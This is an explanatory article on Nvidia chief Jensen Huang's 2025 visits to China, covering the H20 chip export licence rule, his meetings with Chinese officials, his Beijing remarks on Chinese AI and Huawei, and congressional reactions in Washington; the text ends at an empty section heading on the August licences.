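# Jensen Huang's 2025 visits to China and his dealings with Beijing officials

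## The H20 chip, the US licence rule and Huang's meetings in China

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. He travelled to China three times between January and July 2025. He spent the January trip mainly at New Year parties with his staff. In April he returned days after the US government stopped sales of the H20, the main AI chip Nvidia could still legally sell there, and met a Chinese vice premier. In July, as the US government prepared to allow H20 sales again, he spoke at a state-run trade fair and met the commerce minister. Most of what the public knows about his talks with officials comes from readouts, the short official summaries published after meetings. Huang added a few sentences of his own, and one newspaper cited unnamed sources.

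### The H20 and the April licence requirement

For several years the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China because it worries that Beijing could use them to strengthen its military. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. It launched the H20 in early 2024, after Washington tightened the limits in 2023, according to *Nvidia Chief Holds Rare Meeting with Chinese Official* by Liu and Jia (2025) in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin.

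The 2023 limits were based on processing power, so Nvidia reduced only that in the H20 and left the memory fast. By the specifications usually quoted, an H20 does about 148 trillion calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, compared with about 990 trillion for the H100, a chip of the same generation that Nvidia sold elsewhere. But the H20 moves data in and out of its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100. Training speed depends mostly on raw calculation, whereas a finished model answering users spends much of its time fetching its parameters from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for running models. Liu and Jia add that it outperformed most Chinese AI chips and worked with all of Nvidia's software, which made it popular with the big Chinese technology companies.

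On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages in a securities filing. The requirement also covered Hong Kong, Macau, other countries under US arms embargoes, and companies with headquarters or parents in any of these places. It also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips pass data to one another) or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting bandwidth, which Nvidia had not reduced in the H20. Geopolitechs' July newsletter article *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* put the limits at 1.4 terabytes a second for memory and 300 gigabytes a second for interconnect, well below what the H20 offers.

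Washington's stated reason for the licence rule was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Some critics thought this had already happened. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, reports that one group accused the internet company Tencent of putting H20s into a site for training a large model. The group thought this probably violated supercomputer rules that were already in force.

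The new rule still allowed the Commerce Department to grant licences, so it was not formally a ban, though much of the press called it one. Reuters reported that it was unclear how many licences the department would grant, if any.

Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to about $5.5 billion in the quarter ending 27 April for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. These charges covered chips and parts that Nvidia had already made or promised to buy and might now be unable to sell. They did not include lost future sales, which were worth more. Liu and Jia cite a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that a complete ban would cut Nvidia's annual revenue by $14 billion to $18 billion. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's total revenue from China was $17.1 billion, or 13 percent of its revenue worldwide.

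### The trips of 2025

Huang said he was visiting China in January mainly to celebrate the approaching Chinese New Year with employees, according to *Nvidia CEO Huang Chats With R&D Team in Shanghai* (Qian, 2025). *Nvidia CEO Skips Trump's Inauguration for Lunar New Year Visit in China* (zhangxinyue, 2025) gives a fuller itinerary, from Shenzhen through Taiwan to Beijing and Shanghai. Because of the trip, he missed Donald Trump's inauguration in Washington on 20 January, which Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos attended. Fortune (2025) described the trip as long planned.

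These accounts of Huang's January 2025 visit mention no Chinese officials, which fits his earlier habits. TechNode (2024) reported that when he visited in January 2024, his first trip to the mainland since the pandemic began, Nvidia specifically said he had no meetings with government officials.

| Date (2025) | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Shenzhen | Annual meeting of Nvidia's local branch |
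| 16 January | Taichung, Taiwan | Supply chain event |
| 19 January | Beijing | Arrival in the capital |
| 21 January | Shanghai | Research staff and New Year party |
| 17 April | Beijing | Ren Hongbin, head of a state trade body; Vice Premier He Lifeng; reportedly Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek |
| 18 April | Shanghai | Mayor Gong Zheng |
| 15 July | Beijing | Ren Hongbin |
| 16 July | Beijing | Speech at the opening of the supply chain expo |
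| 17 July | Beijing | Commerce Minister Wang Wentao |

Xinhua, the state news agency, counted Huang's July trip as his third visit of the year in *Nvidia CEO eyes "great future" in Chinese market* (2025). He may have made a fourth before December, but none is well documented. The later trip that drew wide attention was in 2026, when he joined a US business delegation to China at the last minute. A Chinese professor discussed his presence there in Peking University's iGCU interview *Wang Dong* (2026).

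### April: Beijing and Shanghai

Huang landed in Beijing on Thursday 17 April, two days after Nvidia announced the $5.5 billion charge. He wore a suit instead of his black leather jacket. Officially, he was the guest of the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), a state body that organises trade fairs and manages relations with foreign companies. *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025) cites a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV as its source for the invitation.

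The Financial Times gave a different account of how the visit began. Citing one unnamed person, it reported that Nvidia had requested a meeting and that the State Council, China's cabinet, had accepted earlier that week. The report also ran in The Irish Times as *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang flies to Beijing for talks* (2025). Both accounts can be true, since a formal invitation may well follow a private request, but they give different impressions of which side needed the other.

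Huang met Ren Hongbin, the CCPIT's chairman, and state media accounts of their conversation differ. In CGTN's *NVIDIA CEO visits Beijing, reaffirms commitment to China cooperation*, Huang says that tighter US export controls have had a significant impact on Nvidia's business. A Chinese-language version by 青云 (2025), *黄仁勋:中国是非常重要的市场*, gives that sentence as a direct quotation. Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing, stresses importance of China market* (2025) omits the remark. There Huang says only that China is a very important market and that Nvidia wants to continue cooperating, and the reporter adds the limits on the H20 as background. Liu and Jia present his comment on the controls as an answer to a question, so he may have made it to journalists rather than to Ren. None of these versions includes any remarks by Ren.

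Huang also promised products that would comply with the rules, but translations differ on which rules he meant. RTHK's *Nvidia CEO in Beijing as US tech curbs threaten sales* (2025) quotes him in English on products "compliant with the regulations". The Chinese text has "regulatory requirements", without naming a country. Tam and Tam rendered this as compliance with US export controls, and Liu and Jia as compliance with export regulations. He probably meant US export rules, since he spoke in the week of the licence requirement, but his wording could also include Chinese rules.

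He Lifeng received Huang the same day at the Great Hall of the People, the seat of China's legislature, as Global Times' *Chinese vice premier meets with Nvidia CEO* (2025) reported. He Lifeng was a much more senior contact, as one of China's vice premiers and a member of the Politburo, the small body of leaders at the top of the Communist Party. The official readout, Xinhua's *China welcomes more US-funded companies to deepen presence in China* (2025), gives the vice premier three paragraphs and Huang one, all in paraphrase. He Lifeng praised the Chinese market as fertile ground for foreign investment and the best place to apply new technology. The vice premier also welcomed more US companies, "including Nvidia", and suggested that success in China would give them the upper hand in global competition. Huang said he was optimistic about China's economy, wanted to deepen Nvidia's presence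 there, and was ready to play an active part in trade cooperation between the two countries.

That readout does not mention the H20, export controls, the 145 percent tariff that the White House had by then put on Chinese imports, or the antitrust investigation into Nvidia that China's regulator had announced in December. It would be a mistake to rely on single words, because accounts based on Xinhua vary. The French news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Nvidia CEO in Beijing as US tech curbs, trade war threaten sales*, also worked from Xinhua but described Huang as looking "favourably upon the potential of the Chinese economy", which is slightly different from being optimistic about its prospects.

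Huang went on to Shanghai, where he met Mayor Gong Zheng on 18 April. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025), Gong encouraged Nvidia to seize the opportunities of China's vast market and work more closely with local companies, while Huang called the city a key research base for Nvidia. Huang also spoke of the company's dedication to "complying with the laws of all countries", a commitment that covers both US and Chinese law.

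Readouts of this sort are good evidence that a meeting took place, because they give the date and the names of those present, often with a photograph, and the guest can contradict them the same day. There is no sign that Nvidia disputed any of these. They are also good evidence of the host's message, because the host's staff chose the words. They are weak evidence of what the two sides actually negotiated, because one side writes them, usually in paraphrase, and can leave out whatever it likes. Xinhua's version of the Ren meeting, for example, left out Huang's complaint about export controls, which CGTN reported. He Lifeng's readout does not mention the H20, but that does not prove that the two men avoided the subject. Nvidia had just lost its main product for the Chinese market, and it would be odd if neither had mentioned it.

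### The reported meeting with DeepSeek's founder

The Financial Times also reported, citing two people familiar with the trip, that Huang met Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, in Beijing. The meeting does not appear in any readout. DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up and Nvidia customer, had triggered a fall in US technology shares in January with its cheaply trained model. The two men reportedly discussed how to design the next generation of chips for China to meet customers' needs and both governments' regulatory requirements.

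The Financial Times cited two sources for Huang's meeting with Liang and one for his meeting with He Lifeng, which it reported in the same article. *Nvidia CEO Met Chinese Vice-Premier, DeepSeek Founder, FT Says* (Warburton, 2025) summarised the article for Bloomberg at 5.23 in the afternoon, Beijing time, about four hours before the Global Times item on He Lifeng. The newspaper was therefore right, and early, about the only meeting that could be checked, which supports its account of the meeting with Liang but does not confirm it. Nvidia declined to comment. A brief undated notice from Yicai, probably from the same days, says the company announced Huang's departure from Beijing but gave no details on whether he would see Liang. Other outlets repeated the story, but Bloomberg and Trivium China's *Jensen Huang visits Beijing* (2025) both credited it to the Financial Times, so it still rests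 on one report.

Trivium's analysts reasonably wondered where Huang would find the confidence to invest in another chip, since the US government had just closed off one that Nvidia had built to satisfy US rules and could do the same to the next. They also wondered whether Trump had promised him something. Huang may simply have asked a large customer what it wanted, without either side committing to anything. Publicity would have been awkward in either case, because members of the US Congress were then demanding to know whether DeepSeek had obtained chips that the export rules forbade.

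### July: the expo week

Huang's third visit centred on the China International Supply Chain Expo, which the CCPIT organises. Before it opened, photographs of him with Lei Jun, the founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, appeared online (Chen, *Jensen Huang meets Lei Jun as Nvidia prepares Beijing expo debut*). On 15 July he met Ren Hongbin again. CCPIT's *Ren Hongbin Meets NVIDIA Founder and CEO Jensen Huang* (2025) is two sentences long and quotes nobody. It lists the topics as exchanges between China and the United States in AI, supply chain cooperation, and better conditions for foreign companies in China. It includes no complaint from Huang like the one he made in April. He had less to complain about, since Nvidia announced that same day that Washington had promised to license the H20.

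Huang met the commerce minister, Wang Wentao, on 17 July. Wang mentioned the meeting at a press conference the next day and remarked that Huang had been dominating social media, but he gave no details of their talk, according to Reuters' *China commerce minister meets with Nvidia CEO* (2025). His ministry then released a statement, which Reuters used for a fuller story published in Malay Mail (2025). In the statement, Wang said that China's policy of attracting foreign investment would not change and that the door would only open wider. He hoped that Nvidia and other multinational companies would offer Chinese customers "high-quality and reliable" goods and services. Huang called the Chinese market very attractive and offered to deepen cooperation with Chinese partners in AI.

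This does not mention export controls either. Zhong (2025) reported that the ministry issued a separate statement that Friday urging the United States to give up zero-sum thinking. Officials kept their dispute with the US government separate from their welcome to a US company.

The official accounts from April and July share much of their stock language: the market is vast or has huge potential, China is opening up, and Huang wants to "deepen" his company's presence or cooperation. Both He Lifeng and Wang name Nvidia as one example of a larger group, US-funded enterprises in April and multinational companies in July, which suggests that they were also addressing every other foreign company that might be thinking of leaving. The only new element in July is the word "reliable". It could be an indirect criticism of a supplier whose deliveries Washington can stop. It could equally be a stock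 adjective that ministries use for products, and nothing else in the statement settles which reading is right.

Huang and Nvidia gave fewer details about the meetings. Huang told reporters at the expo that officials had described China to him as open and stable (Catterall, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'doing our best' to serve China*, AFP). He also said the officials wanted to know that Nvidia was still investing in China and still trying to serve the market, which the readouts do not mention. He did not say which officials. Nvidia confirmed in a blog post on the trip that Huang met "government and industry officials" in Beijing, but named none of them. The company declined to comment on the meeting with Wang.

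He Lifeng, Huang's most senior host in April, does not seem to have received him again in July. The vice premier attended the expo's opening on 16 July, but Xinhua's official readout of his speech there, *China promotes win-win outcomes in global industrial, supply chains* (2025), does not mention a meeting with Huang. The CCPIT's newspaper, China Trade News (2025), covered the ceremony in two items, one with Huang among the speakers and the other on He Lifeng, and neither mentions a meeting between them. In April, by contrast, Xinhua published a readout and a photograph of their meeting within hours. A short or private conversation in July is possible, but the contact reported in the press was public. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Jensen Huang Visits China, Says "Chinese AI Is World-Class"*, Huang opened his speech by greeting the vice premier from the stage in Chinese.

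## What Huang said in public in Beijing in July 2025

Reporters followed Huang for most of the week and he answered their questions freely, so his public remarks are much easier to check than his talks with officials. He announced that Nvidia expected to sell the H20 in China again, praised Chinese AI in a speech at the expo, and took questions at a hotel for about 90 minutes. He also gave interviews to state television, Xinhua and the newspaper China Daily.

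### The H20 announcement and a new chip

Nvidia broke the news itself, in a blog post late on Monday 14 July in the United States, already Tuesday in Beijing. It did not yet have licences to sell the H20 again, but wrote that it was filing applications, that the US government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted", and that it hoped to start deliveries soon.

Huang was less precise on camera. Kurtenbach's *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (2025) quotes him as saying that the government "has approved for us filing licenses to start shipping H20s". He presumably meant that Washington had agreed to approve the applications, since Nvidia had been free to file them since April. Some reporters took him to mean that the licenses had already been granted. Global Times' *H20 chips cleared for sales to Chinese market* (2025) prints almost the same quotation,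 but its opening sentence has Huang saying that the US government "has granted export permits". In Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO lauds China's AI development* (2025), an interview from the same day, he called it "very, very good news".

At the expo on 16 July, Huang told reporters that Nvidia had not yet received a licence, and he would not say when he expected one, according to the Taiwanese financial site Anue. That afternoon, he said the government was "processing the licenses" and that he expected them "very shortly", as Caixin's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025) reported.

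His remarks about orders are harder to reconcile. "There are many order books already in," he said that morning, according to a Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published as *Nvidia CEO Huang Hails Chinese AI Models As 'World Class'*. TechNode reports that he also told a Yicai reporter some buyers were already waiting for delivery. By the afternoon he said no new orders had come in. Both statements can be true if the morning's orders dated from before April, when the licence rule stopped shipments. But Zhang (2025) mentions in *Nvidia CEO* that earlier orders had fallen through, so customers may have had to place some of them again.

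Huang also warned that an AI supercomputer could take up to nine months from order to completion, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the briefing. Chips Nvidia already had in stock could presumably ship sooner.

The same blog post announced a new graphics processor for China, the RTX PRO, which Nvidia called "fully compliant" with the export rules. It was not a successor to the H20. Nvidia aimed it at "digital twins", detailed computer simulations of factories, warehouses or robots. Engineers can use them to test a production line before building it, or to train a robot without breaking anything. Huang thought the chip suited China because so many companies there were working on robots and smart factories. The post gave no specifications, price or release date. Geopolitechs says many people took it for a chip long rumoured under the name 6000D.

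### The speech at the expo

Huang spoke at the opening ceremony on the morning of 16 July, wearing a dark Chinese-style jacket. He began in Chinese, called China's supply chain a miracle and explained that he had grown up in the United States. According to Anue's text, he added that speaking Chinese made him very nervous, and he soon switched to English so as not to torture the audience any longer. He spent much of the rest of the speech on Nvidia's history and on Chinese companies and products that use AI, such as Tencent's messaging app WeChat and the delivery firm Meituan.

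Huang's remarks on Chinese AI models made the headlines. He called the models "world class" and described China's open-source AI as "a catalyst for global progress" that gives every country and industry "a chance to join the AI revolution". Catterall and Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) quote the words about the AI revolution identically, as does TechRepublic's *NVIDIA CEO Praises China's Open Source AI as 'Catalyst for Global Progress'* (2025), which took them from CNBC. Huang delivered this part in English, so the quotes are not translations and their wording is fairly secure.

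The list of companies he praised is less secure:

| Account | Companies named | Developers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitechs (full text) | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu | Over 1.5 million |
| TechNode | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu | Over 1.5 million |
| The Asia Business Daily | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, Baidu | Over 1.5 million |
| Anue (full text) | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Baidu | 1 million |
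| Deccan Chronicle | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent | Not given |
| TechRepublic | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot | Not given |

He probably named all five companies in the longer lists. Reuters seems to have shortened the list for the story in Deccan Chronicle. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, may have been added by mistake from his other remarks that week, because he praised Kimi several times. Anue's text looks less reliable than the other full version because it says OpenAI was working in 2016 on AlexNet, an image-recognition program that researchers in Toronto had finished in 2012.

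A Reuters story on the South African site TechCentral reports that Huang, who was born in Taiwan, called himself "Chinese" in the speech, a politically sensitive remark. It appears in neither of the two published full texts, but both outlets say they edited theirs. An editor may have cut the remark, or the reporter may have condensed what Huang said about his upbringing. It would take a recording to settle the matter.

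### Why a chip company likes open models

An AI model is essentially a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and charge for access, while developers of open models publish them so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further for a particular job. People often call open models "open-source", as Huang does, although many developers release the weights without the training data.

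In the speech, Huang argued that openness lets more countries and industries take part in AI and helps with safety because people can work together on standards, tests and protective measures. He expanded on this the next day in a public conversation with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, published in Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang's Fireside Chat with Wang Jian at the Chain Expo*. Huang said that researchers have long published their ideas, and that open models let them share the engineering too, so a whole community improves the work instead of one company's staff. A hospital or a bank, he said, can adapt the models to its needs. He also called open source "the safest path" because outsiders can inspect what a developer has done.

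The safety argument is the weakest part. Outside scrutiny helps people find faults, but a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Huang did not address these problems in the conversation with Wang.

Huang also had a commercial reason to like open models, since their development drives sales of Nvidia's chips, as Caixin pointed out. DeepSeek's model is free to download, but every company that does so has to buy or rent hardware to run it, and much of the world's AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Closed models need chips too, but a few very large companies buy most of those, and some of them, such as Google, design their own, which a smaller user such as a hospital group is unlikely to do.

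The link can break if engineers adapt an open model to run well on a rival's chips. Huang seemed well aware of this. Nvidia's blog post quotes him telling reporters in Washington that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack", meaning American chips and their software. He left that line out of his speech in Beijing.

On the state television programme *Face to Face*, Huang said that DeepSeek had redesigned much of how its R1 model works to get the most out of the H20, according to Huanqiu's *黄仁勋谈中国AI市场*, which carries the broadcaster's account of the interview. According to the same account, DeepSeek built on the H20. That may be true of running the model, but DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip for China. The interviewer also asked who would gain and who would lose if Nvidia could sell China its best chips. Huang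 avoided the question by saying that restrictions often produce inventions, and named R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Kimi as examples. This was a rather awkward point for him to make, since he wanted the restrictions loosened.

Huang was praising his customers at an event run by his hosts, a day after announcing that he hoped to sell them chips again, so we cannot tell from the speech what he thinks in private. But *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a year later he was still calling open models like Kimi "excellent" and urging Washington not to ban them. That audience was much less friendly, so he was not merely flattering Beijing, though Nvidia stood to gain from the argument there too.

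### The afternoon press briefing

Huang, back in his leather jacket, met journalists from more than 30 outlets that afternoon at the Mandarin Oriental Qianmen hotel. The organisers had planned an orderly press conference, but reporters crowded around him asking for autographs and selfies, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

Geopolitechs published the longest English version of the briefing, but it seems to contain errors. One passage, on a million Chinese developers and on open source as a catalyst for progress, matches Anue's text of the morning speech almost line by line. Huang may have repeated himself, but more likely whoever compiled the transcript mixed the two events. The transcript also calls DeepSeek's R1 the first open-source "inference" model. Chinese uses the same word for inference and reasoning, and Huang must have meant reasoning, the ability to work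 through a problem in steps. Even so, the claim is doubtful, because Alibaba had released a preview of an open reasoning model, QwQ, about two months before R1.

Much of the briefing was about how fast China was moving. Huang divided AI into computing infrastructure, models and applications, and thought Chinese companies were moving fastest in applications because competition there was so fierce. He was not very concerned about who had the most intelligent model. He said that employers do not hire on IQ scores, and that users would likewise care most about whether a model gets the job done.

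He also said, as he did all week, that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. In Zhang's version, China trains about half of them, which is a different claim because many researchers who studied in China work abroad. None of these reports gives a source for the figure.

Xinhua quotes Huang as saying, "I hope to get more advanced chips into China than H20." He argued that technology keeps advancing and the permitted chips should improve with it. He also said that Nvidia would keep investing and hiring in China, but gave no figures.

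The Reuters story in TechCentral lists a "wonderful" meeting with He Lifeng among Huang's engagements on the trip. The adjective sounds like Huang's own. If the report is right, the two men met again in July, although the official accounts of the expo do not mention it.

### Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, makes the Ascend AI chips that compete with Nvidia's in China. Huang told the briefing that anyone who discounted Huawei or Chinese manufacturing was "deeply naive". Asked whether Huawei's chips could eventually replace Nvidia's for training large language models, he replied "that's just a matter of time", according to Liu and Zheng (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Hails China's AI Innovation, Seeks Win-Win Path*.

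Sources differ on his next remark, about Huawei. In Geopolitechs' version, he said Huawei had reached "comparable levels" to Nvidia in a short time. Liu and Zheng quote him in English as saying that Nvidia has been at this for 30 years and Huawei for a few, and that "the fact that they're already on the dance floor" shows how formidable Huawei is. The dance floor remark is much weaker praise than saying Huawei is as good as Nvidia. The English quotation is more reliable because Geopolitechs translated and tidied its text.

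Huang called Huawei "a formidable technology company" in the China Daily interview that appears in CCPIT's *Nvidia chief lauds China's tech savvy* (2025). On *Face to Face*, he described it as a competitor he admired, not an enemy. He added that China's AI market would advance with or without Nvidia, and that Huawei would find its own solutions if Nvidia were absent.

This praise was useful to Nvidia, because if Huawei can fill the gap, keeping Nvidia out of China mostly helps Huawei and the case for export controls looks weaker. But some evidence supported Huang. The broadcaster's account of the interview cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Chinese suppliers raised their share of China's data-centre accelerator market from 14 percent in 2023 to 34.6 percent in 2024. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang*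 (2026).

*What messages did Nvidia CEO deliver in Beijing?* (Wu, Huang and Chen, 2025), Xinhua's summary of the week, reports that Jensen Huang welcomed the rise of Chinese competitors but does not name Huawei. It also lists among his "key messages" that cooperation between China and the United States "must outpace rivalry". The reporters wrote that phrase, and the closest statement they quote from him is that "there's always room in any house for at least two people".

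### How he described his own part

Kurtenbach reported that Huang had met Trump days before flying to Beijing, and that he and other technology executives had been lobbying the president to lift the restrictions. In Beijing, Huang said of Trump, "I don't think I changed his mind." He said his job was to inform governments about technology and the unintended consequences of their policies, and that everything after that was out of Nvidia's control.

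Huang credited the two governments for the change. Reuters quotes him as saying it "was really related to the constructive and positive discussions" between them on export controls. Quartz's *Nvidia just re-entered China. CEO Jensen Huang is already talking upgrades* quotes him as saying it "came out of constructive discussions". The meaning is close, but Reuters' clumsier wording is more likely to be what he said.

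A reporter at the briefing asked Huang how he balanced Washington and Beijing. "I'm not balancing anything," he said, adding that he needed good relations with both. He also distanced himself from China's own recent export controls, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Semafor's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang praises China tech during Beijing visit* (2025). When reporters asked how Washington would take the visit, he said he had told Trump about it beforehand and that Trump had replied, "Have a great trip".

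Huang's modesty is poor evidence of how much influence he had, because boasting in Beijing that he had changed Trump's mind would have embarrassed the president while Nvidia was still waiting for its licences.

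## How Washington received the visits

The day before Huang landed in Beijing in April, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on China, wrote to ask him about DeepSeek's supply of Nvidia chips. The next letters came from two senators, who were more interested in Nvidia's plans in China and whom Huang would meet there.

### The Shanghai research centre

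On 16 May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia planned to open a research centre in Shanghai, and that Huang had discussed it with Mayor Gong Zheng during his April visit. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Huang about the plan on 28 May. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. They made three objections in the letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

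Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others, so its most valuable property is knowledge. The senators feared that engineers could pass on its technology "without physical evidence and without a license". Nvidia had already said that its core designs would stay outside China, but this did not reassure them. They also feared that the centre would train engineers for Chinese competitors, citing Biren, a Chinese chip company under US sanctions that they said former Nvidia employees had founded.

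The senators' other objection was that the centre would reportedly study what Chinese customers wanted and how to supply it within the US limits. They wrote that this risked violating "the spirit, if not the written word" of the export rules. The legal complaint is weak, because a company that designs a chip to stay under a limit is obeying the limit. But Nvidia had designed the H20 this way, and the government had then decided that the chip was too powerful. It was therefore reasonable for the senators to ask whether Nvidia meant to raise its chips' AI performance substantially while staying technically below the thresholds.

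They gave Huang until 20 June to answer this and many other questions, including ones about the centre's budget, the share of Chinese nationals in its technical jobs, and any subsidies. They also asked whether Chinese officials had ever demanded technology in return for market access. That question is directly relevant to Huang's meetings because no readout would mention such a demand. Banks was blunter in his office's press release, *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), saying that no American company should help the Chinese Communist Party "close the AI gap".

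An Nvidia spokesperson said the company was simply leasing new space for existing employees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*. That description makes the project sound much smaller but omits what the employees would work on. It also seems inconsistent with the advertisements for Shanghai engineers that the senators had quoted.

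### The letter before the July trip

Banks and Warren wrote again on 11 July, as Huang prepared to leave for Beijing. They asked him not to meet companies that work with China's military or intelligence services, companies on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence), or companies suspected of undermining export controls. They feared that the trip might "legitimize companies that cooperate closely with the Chinese military" and that Huang might discuss gaps in the controls that Chinese companies could exploit.

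The senators asked for more than the law requires. An American executive may talk to a company on the Entity List, but needs a licence to supply it with controlled goods or technical information. Their third category was also very broad, since they did not say whose suspicion would count. It would probably have covered DeepSeek, because a US official had told Reuters in June that the company was helping China's military and evading export controls. Neither Xiaomi nor Alibaba, whose executives Huang saw in Beijing that week, was on the Entity List. The senators did not ask him to avoid government officials.

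Nvidia's spokesperson defended doing business in China in an emailed reply quoted by Export Compliance Daily, but made no promise about whom Huang would meet. "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard," the spokesperson said, adding that China's many developers were creating open-source models and non-military applications.

### Huang's case and the answers to it

In a CNN interview broadcast on 13 July, Huang said Americans did not have to worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips, because neither country's military would build its systems on the other's technology. He said the Chinese military did not need Nvidia's chips and could not rely on them, since Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

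This argument makes sense for equipment that needs a steady supply of parts from its maker, but it is much less convincing for data-centre chips, which keep working for years after delivery whatever Washington does next. A military could use the chips it had while waiting for Chinese ones. It could also have a civilian company do the computing on its behalf, without owning the chips itself. Banks and Warren had this in mind when they mentioned "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

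There is also some evidence of military demand. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a group accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and said that China sought such chips for "military modernization efforts", weapons design and surveillance. Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, quoted this in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 3 December 2025, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. The prosecutors' account of why China wants the chips contradicts Huang's claim that the military would stay away from them, but it does not show how many the military has or how it uses them.

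Huang's other main argument was that the export controls would help create a rival to Nvidia, because software ties developers to particular chips. A program written for Nvidia's CUDA platform needs reworking before it runs well on a Huawei chip, so a developer who has learned CUDA has a good reason to keep buying Nvidia. Huang argued that if Chinese developers could not get Nvidia chips, they would write for Huawei's instead, and their software would make those chips more useful to everyone else. Huawei could then sell the chips abroad.

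Critics reply that China is determined to build its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. Huang came close to conceding this in Beijing, when he said it was only a matter of time before Huawei could replace Nvidia. If so, sales would only delay the switch, while giving Chinese AI companies better hardware in the meantime. Warren and Kim pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had called the ban on chip shipments his biggest problem.

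They also argued that every advanced chip sold to China is one that an American start-up, university or national laboratory cannot buy. This applies better to the chip they were writing about, Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20 and which American customers want. It barely applies to the H20s that Nvidia had already built for China and could not easily sell elsewhere, though new H20s would compete with other chips for factory capacity and memory.

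Much of the dispute depends on how quickly China can make enough good chips of its own. If it can do so soon, withholding the H20 achieves little. The US government's 2025 estimate favoured the critics. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. That was far too few to replace what Nvidia had been selling.

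### Why the policy changed in July

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, four days before Nvidia's announcement about the H20. Nvidia mentioned the meeting in its blog post, and Huang spoke about it in Beijing.

Lutnick gave two reasons for the decision on 15 July. On CNBC he said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He told Reuters that the H20 was also part of a trade deal on magnets. In April China had restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, which worried American car makers, and the two governments had negotiated over the restrictions in London in June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise called the H20 a negotiating chip.

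The two reasons do not fit together very well. If selling the H20 is good for the United States, China should not have had to give anything in return. But a government may well offer something it was already half inclined to give up. Huang also credited talks between the two governments when he spoke to reporters in Beijing, which agrees with the trade explanation. No published text of the deal names the H20, so the link to magnets rests on what Lutnick and Bessent said.

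The New York Times gave Huang a much larger role. Its 17 July article by Tripp Mickle was headlined "How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China". Unnamed people familiar with the White House meeting told the paper that Huang had pressed Trump to reopen sales, arguing that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving the Chinese market to local rivals was a grave mistake. Warren and Kim later wrote that exports had resumed "following NVIDIA's lobbying", but their letter cites the same article and so is not an independent source.

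Stories of this kind call for caution. On 9 April, NPR reported, also from unnamed sources, that the administration had backed off its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. That same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence for the chip.

Lutnick's remark about addicted developers was a cruder version of Huang's software argument. By July the administration had clearly adopted that argument, whether from Huang or from David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, who held similar views. It is less clear whether the argument persuaded officials to make the trade or gave them a respectable reason for one they wanted anyway.

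Opposition came from both parties. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to object. On 28 July, 20 security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked Lutnick to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20 could do harm even though Nvidia made better chips, because it was good at running finished models. This ability had become more important since the H20's launch because the newest reasoning models generate long passages of working before they answer, so each use takes far more computing.

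### The August licences

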